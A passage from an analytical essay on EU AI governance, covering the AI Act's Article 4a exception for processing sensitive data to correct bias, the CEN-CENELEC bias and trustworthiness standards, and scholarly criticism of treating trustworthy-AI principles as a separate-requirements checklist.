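The GDPR generally bans the use of sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity. The original AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Omnibus's recitals give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so comparing groups by sex or age does not depend on Article 4a.

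The Commission had proposed to lower the legal test from strict necessity to plain necessity. The EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test in a joint opinion of January 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet these conditions, among others:

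- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The conditions protect privacy but make bias somewhat harder to detect. Under Article 4a alone, a European hospital could test software such as the care-management program by comparing ethnic groups itself, but it could not pass the data to outside researchers or the manufacturer, who would need another legal basis. If a hospital corrects a bias, deletes the data and wants to check two years later whether the correction has lasted, it will have to collect people's ethnicity again.

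Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them. Only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, under Article 10, and that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Lawmakers let the permission apply sooner so that providers could prepare. Until the duty starts, a bank that suspects its credit program of ethnic bias may investigate under strict conditions, but it does not breach Article 10 if it chooses not to.

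### The European standards

The Act's wording is too general for an engineer to work from. Article 10, for example, requires "appropriate measures" against bias but does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to the European standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

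The committee's first major standard for the Act covers quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough votes in a consultation that ended in January and drew 1,288 comments. By July it had been published as EN 18286, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The standards on risk management, bias, datasets and trustworthiness were still in development.

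Between February and July, the committee split the part of the trustworthiness standard that covered logging, transparency and human oversight into a separate part for each. The draft on logging went out for comment in May, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's project page, lists a draft on human oversight for September. The division suits engineers because keeping logs and writing instructions are different jobs, regardless of which principle they serve.

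The bias standard, prEN 18283, has a more serious problem of definition. ETUC describes the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, according to their own specifications. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* says only that the standard "includes" such bias, so the scope may be broader. On the narrow reading, bias means an unintended deviation from the company's own specification. The care-management software was specified to predict cost, so on that reading it would have had very little bias to manage.

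The draft sets this definition within the framework of the AI Act, whose Article 10 makes no exception for intentional bias. A provider that followed a narrow standard would therefore still have to deal with the other biases that Article 10 covers. But it might not notice them, because a company that buys a standard on bias will probably assume that it covers all the relevant bias. According to ETUC, a proposed international standard for health care organisations instead addresses models that are less accurate for certain groups of patients, or affect them differently, in ways that may unfairly disadvantage them. That description would cover the care-management software.

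Outsiders have little influence over which definition the committee adopts, because the drafts are confidential while it works on them. In September 2025 the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. A civil society organisation had complained that the standards bodies need not publish information about the people involved (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). The complaint concerns the committee's transparency and accountability, which are two of the Expert Group's requirements that the committee is turning into technical rules.

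## The case against treating the principles as separate requirements

Since the Expert Group published its draft in 2018, critics have objected to dividing trustworthy AI into separate requirements, as the European standards committee is still doing. Some of their arguments are against the distinctions themselves, such as the one between fairness and accountability. Others are only against using the requirements as a checklist, where assessors examine each one alone and treat passing them all as proof that a system is trustworthy. Arguments against the checklist can succeed without showing that the distinctions are wrong.

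### One demand under several headings

The circularity argument starts from how the 2019 Guidelines define and defend their own terms:

1. Procedural fairness, as the Expert Group defines it, requires an accountable party and an explicable decision-making process.
2. The group's reason for explicability is that people cannot contest a decision without information about it, and contesting decisions is part of procedural fairness.
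3. The group bases its accountability requirement on fairness, and both include redress.
4. If a document defines or defends several ideas by means of one another, those ideas express a single demand.
5. Therefore the list counts one demand, that people can challenge a decision, three times.

The first three premises are accurate. The fourth is false, because one condition can be necessary for another without being the same condition. The scholarship applicant got a complete explanation but had no appeal. Suppose a council stops a tenant's housing benefit and has an appeals panel, but keeps its reason secret, so she argues about her income when the problem was her address. Another council might give the reason and hear the appeal, but take eight months, by which time the tenant has lost the flat. To fix these failures, the foundation would have to set up an appeals panel, the first council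 would have to state its reasons in its letters, and the second would have to hire more staff.

The Expert Group's reasoning isn't really circular either. The claims that a fair procedure needs explanations and that explanations matter because they make a procedure fair both treat explanations as a means to fairness. For the reasoning to be circular, fairness would also have to matter only because it produces explanations, and nobody believes that.

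The argument is stronger against individual items. Redress belongs to both the fairness principle and the accountability requirement, and auditability is both a substitute for explanation and a part of accountability. A hospital that added up scores for the seven requirements would count a missing appeals procedure twice, the same mistake as counting one advantage under both explicability and non-maleficence. It should record each fault once and note which requirements it affects, which it can do while keeping all the distinctions between them.

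### Ends and means on the same list

Canca, of the AI Ethics Lab, makes a different complaint in Communications of the ACM's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (2020). Most lists mix core principles, which concern things valuable for their own sake, with instrumental ones, which protect those things. Canca recognises three core principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (which here includes avoiding harm) and justice. Consent, privacy, transparency and accountability are all instrumental. Accountability, for example, serves justice by assigning responsibility and prevents harm by deterring people from causing it. The argument runs:

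1. Some principles on the usual lists matter for their own sake, and others matter only for what they protect.
2. If a principle matters only for what it protects, an organisation may replace it with another means that protects the same things equally well.
3. An organisation may not replace a core principle in this way.
4. Therefore a list that gives both sorts of principle the same standing misleads the people who use it.

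Canca compares a program that helps judges decide on bail and parole with one that optimises a car's energy use. Explainability is crucial for the judges' program, because it lets judges and defendants engage with the program and watch for unfairness. Drivers need information about the car program's results and safety, not about how it works, and its developers need rigorous tests. If making the car's program explainable would reduce its accuracy or safety, the developers should give up explainability, and they face no moral dilemma in doing so.

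A real dilemma arises when core principles conflict. In Canca's example, scientists want to build a system that diagnoses a dangerous, highly contagious disease, and they need a lot of personal data that they cannot fully anonymise. Getting proper consent from everyone would delay the system and let more people fall ill, but using the data without consent would violate people's autonomy. No list of principles can settle this case, so Canca would bring in ethicists. Separating core principles from the others is therefore useful in practice, because it helps developers see which conflicts they can solve by changing their method.

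The 2019 Guidelines are partly open to this criticism. They place principles on a level above requirements, but they list explicability alongside autonomy, fairness and the prevention of harm. Canca found only one document that sorted its principles by type, the AI4People paper, which called explicability an "enabling" principle. The draft of the Guidelines was more muddled than the final text. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, which AlgorithmWatch published in 2019 in response to the draft, Loi pointed out that the draft described informed consent as a value, though values are usually broader, such as equality or freedom. Its general demands also included keeping one person's data from ending up in both the training set and the test set. Loi asked why this one technical precaution, though sound, deserved special status.

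Some philosophers would reject the claim that explanations matter only because of what they protect. For instance, Giovanola and Tiribelli's right to justification implies that people are owed reasons regardless of what those reasons achieve.

Canca could answer, as Ursin and colleagues would, that the principles of autonomy and justice already cover a person's claim to be given reasons. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Better testing can replace an explanation that only helps an engineer find faults, since nobody has grounds for complaint if the same faults are found, but it can't replace an explanation owed to a person whom an institution keeps locked up.

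The party that decides whether a replacement is good enough may also profit from it. A bank that sends out 10,000 refusals a year would save money by concluding that an annual audit protects its customers as well as 10,000 letters would. A fixed requirement takes that decision away from the bank, even if the requirement is only a means.

Canca's argument depends on the distinctions between principles, because testing can replace transparency only if the two are different things. The argument counts against giving every item on a checklist equal weight in every case.

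### Agreement on words

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns against celebrating the fact that so many organisations have endorsed similar principles:

1. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings, which require different things in practice.
2. Organisations have agreed on the words without agreeing on the meanings.
3. A principle can guide a developer only once somebody has chosen a meaning.
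4. Therefore agreement on the principles does not settle what a developer should do.

Philosophers call such words essentially contested concepts. People disagree about them sincerely and rationally because their interpretations depend on wider political and moral beliefs. Loi found an example in the draft Guidelines, which said that the "positives and negatives" of AI should be evenly distributed. For a program that advises on parole, this might mean that men and women should have the same chance of release, or that the chance should be the same among men and women who would not reoffend.

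Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for parole, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would reoffend. A perfect program would release the other 60 men and 80 women, which meets only the second reading. A parole board could meet the first by releasing 70 of each, but it would then free at least 10 men who would reoffend and keep at least 10 women in prison who would not. Supporters of either policy could agree with the sentence in the draft.

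Medicine has contested words too, but Mittelstadt thinks it is much better at handling them, for four reasons:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe that sort of duty mainly to their shareholders.
- Doctors have centuries of accounts of what a good doctor does, and revised them after disasters such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable history.
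- Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and precedents that turn principles into decisions about particular cases.
- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer in most countries doesn't need one.

Mittelstadt also argues that no one can deduce a requirement from a principle alone, because the requirement also depends on the technology, the setting and local norms. Each step from principle to requirement involves a new moral choice and needs its own justification. For example, even if fifty-two experts all endorse fairness, their agreement does not support a rule that selection rates must be within 20% of each other.

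Munn (2023) is harsher and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. "Meaningless" is an exaggeration. A vague principle still rules out some conduct, since no serious account of fairness would let an employer reject applicants because the program misread their names. But it can't settle harder cases like the parole example, where a respectable theory supports each side.

The usual defence is that principles are a starting point for writing specific rules. Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, accepts that they have this function but concedes that it is limited, for much the same reasons that Mittelstadt gives. Seger puts more weight on their influence on professional culture. Before medical ethicists promoted respect for autonomy, many doctors assumed that they knew best. Under the same written rule, a doctor who still thinks so may get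 a signature on the consent form and stop there, while one who has absorbed the principle will check that the patient understands the options. Developers who habitually talk about inclusion as well as speed might likewise notice problems that no rule mentions.

Some evidence for this comes from Mittelstadt's side of the debate. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. So the principles Seger defends also need enforcement, and Seger does recommend combining them with binding rules. But this defence does not support any particular way of dividing up the principles. In Seger's view, their number and exact boundaries matter little as long as developers keep discussing them.

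To supply the missing interpretation, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose that an independent ethics board interpret principles for military AI and specify criteria for developing and using each system. This is better than leaving engineers to decide what "fair" means, but a board can settle the meaning only for its own ministry's projects. Two ministries with the same principles may still adopt incompatible criteria.

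According to Smuha, the Expert Group added requirements and an assessment list because it wanted to avoid another bare list of principles that companies could use as an empty public relations exercise. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if it produced a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act meets half of that condition. It is binding, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the 2019 Guidelines as the backbone of its approach to trustworthiness, but it does not make a company put the people its system affects ahead of its shareholders. Where the Guidelines go further than the Act, recital 165 only encourages providers to adopt them voluntarily, so Mittelstadt's criticism still applies to those parts.

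People can disagree about what fairness requires and still distinguish it from safety. Those who argue about parole rates would all agree that a robot arm breaking a worker's wrist is a safety issue. Disagreement weakens the case for separating two principles only when people dispute the boundary between them. Equity is the clearest example, because it needs a separate heading if fairness means equal treatment but not if fairness already includes responding to need.

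### A system that passes every check

The last argument concerns what separate checks leave out:

1. A checklist tests a system against each requirement on its own.
2. A system can pass every test and still be objectionable as a whole.
3. Therefore passing every test does not show that a system is trustworthy.
4. Therefore organisations should not treat the requirements as separate.

Testing each principle separately can miss the combined effect of several faults. Suppose a hospital tolerates any fault that affects at most 1 patient in 100, and its booking program has four: it loses appointments, leaks records, gives wrong reasons for delays and misreads foreign names. Each affects exactly 1 patient in 100, so the program passes all four tests. If the faults affect different patients, the program fails 4 in every 100, and if they affect the same patients, 1 in 100 suffers all four and may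 well stop coming to the hospital. None of the four test reports would show either result. Separate reports can also miss the effects in Cresswell's examples, where a technique improves one property and damages another, since a report on privacy may omit how the privacy method affected fairness.

A system's purpose can also be the problem. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes a health insurer that uses AI to raise a customer's premium or refuse cover. The customer would probably distrust the system even if independent agencies had certified that it met every requirement. The paper treats this distrust as reasonable, because good design does not settle whether the decision should be automated at all. The insurer bought the system to serve its own interests, so a certificate that the system works as designed does little to reassure the customer, although in some cases the customer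 will simply dislike the result.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, find a version of this mistake in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In their reading, the proposal treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. It bans systems with unacceptable risks and requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. They find the same idea in the 2019 Guidelines, which tell developers to prevent "unacceptable harm".

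Laux and colleagues mainly object that the proposal would leave developers to make most decisions about what is acceptable, although developers have a financial interest in the answer. Suppose a council's fraud program wrongly accuses 2 of every 1,000 benefit claimants, and its developer judges that rate acceptable. If nearly all the people accused live in one neighbourhood that the council has wrongly targeted before, they may disagree. Laux and colleagues point out that groups with a history of discrimination can reasonably distrust signals that reassure everyone else. They mention two public systems that were widely criticised: a Dutch program that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children.

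They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability, and that it applies to the institution using a system as well as to the system itself. On this view, nobody can certify a complex system as trustworthy before it goes on sale. Loi had raised a related question about the draft, asking when a retrained model becomes a different system that people need to assess again. The response to the draft also asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether people should trust the AI or those behind it. An ordinary code of ethics would be enough if the word adds nothing, but a set of separate tests may miss whatever it does add.

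These are good objections to taking the list as complete, but they don't support the final step of the argument. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as the Expert Group says of its three components. Law and auditing also need separate duties. A court can fine a company for failing to keep logs or examine its data, because the company could know in advance what it had to do and an inspector can prove that it didn't do it. A duty to be "trustworthy overall" would leave a company with no idea what to change and an inspector with almost unlimited discretion. The auditor who tests a program on photos of dark skin also usually has different training from the one who checks the complaints procedure.

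Separate tests can also justify some trust in a system that most people will never examine. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act as dividing up the work of judging AI systems. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, a declaration that a product conforms to EU rules. A patient who sees the mark need not understand the tests behind it, because regulators oversee the certification. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people must judge every system for themselves, but a weaker one to Laux and colleagues, who doubt that the judgement behind the mark is independent.

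The Act as adopted addresses part of their criticism. It requires a provider to judge the overall remaining risk as well as the risk from each hazard, and to monitor a system after selling it. But for many high-risk systems, the provider can still carry out the assessment without an outside body. Someone other than the provider should make the overall judgement and consider whether the system does enough good to justify the remaining risks, a question that none of the seven requirements includes.

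### Proposals to rebuild the list

Several recent papers respond to these problems by regrouping the principles. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares AI guidelines with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. It arrives at four principles: reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. This list restores beneficence, which the Expert Group had removed, and no longer includes fairness and accountability as top-level principles. It may suit a model card, in which a developer can report test results but cannot hold anyone to account, though it would suit a regulator much less.

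*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) instead defines trustworthy AI as technical approaches and tools, and treats auditability, accountability and governance as separate components alongside it. The Open Knowledge Foundation makes a similar division in a blog post. It finds the seven requirements sound but objects to putting technical performance under the same label as oversight and accountability, because the two are difficult in very different ways. Developers can measure whether a model resists attack, whereas oversight needs institutions outside the company. But the two categories overlap. The foundation puts transparency in both and fairness only under oversight, although a skin-cancer program that misses tumours on dark skin also has a technical performance problem.

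Another proposal keeps all seven requirements and links them. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, want to make self-assessment less subjective by treating the requirements and their parts as a network. They apply PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, and a variant called TrustRank, which spreads trust outwards from a chosen set of trusted points. In PageRank, an item scores highly if high-scoring items link to it:

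score = (1 − d) / N + d × (sum of each linking item's score ÷ its number of outgoing links),

where N is the number of items and d is usually 0.85.

Unlike a flat checklist, the method accounts for connections between requirements. But someone still has to choose the links, and that choice can change the scores even when the AI system stays the same. Suppose an assessor links transparency to accountability and fairness, accountability to fairness, and fairness back to transparency. The scores are 0.39 for transparency, 0.21 for accountability and 0.40 for fairness. If a colleague deletes the link from transparency to fairness, all three score 0.33. The method therefore moves the subjective choice to the drawing of the network, where it may be harder to notice.

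The proposals also disagree about where accountability belongs. In their synthesis of earlier reviews, Papademas and colleagues pair it with explicability and put explainability with transparency. AI4People also paired accountability with explicability in 2018, and the Expert Group reversed that choice a few months later. None of these papers shows that organisations would build better systems with its new headings than with the old ones.

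### How practitioners use lists

There is little evidence on how lists of principles affect organisations, and most of it is unfavourable. Mittelstadt reports that people often follow codes to the letter, or as a checklist, without reflecting on them. He cites a study of the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, which found that the code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. The ACM code is a general professional code, and a list of specific questions about a particular system might work better.

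The interview study *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) concludes that many of the EU's principles are widely accepted in theory but remain difficult to implement. It proposes another checklist, of concrete actions for organisations, to supplement standards such as ISO 42001 on managing AI. The paper presents this checklist as a flexible guide because companies and sectors differ so much. Listing actions at least avoids one of Mittelstadt's complaints, since a manager can more easily tell whether somebody has carried out an action than whether a system is fair.

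*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for practitioners, uses its checklist only to help trainees spot possible ethical issues in a project, because people who face a complicated system often don't know where to begin. The checklist is deliberately incomplete, and trainees have to work out for themselves which issues matter in a given case and which aspects of the system need attention most urgently. The framework warns that people may otherwise think they have complied with a requirement once they have answered all the questions about it.
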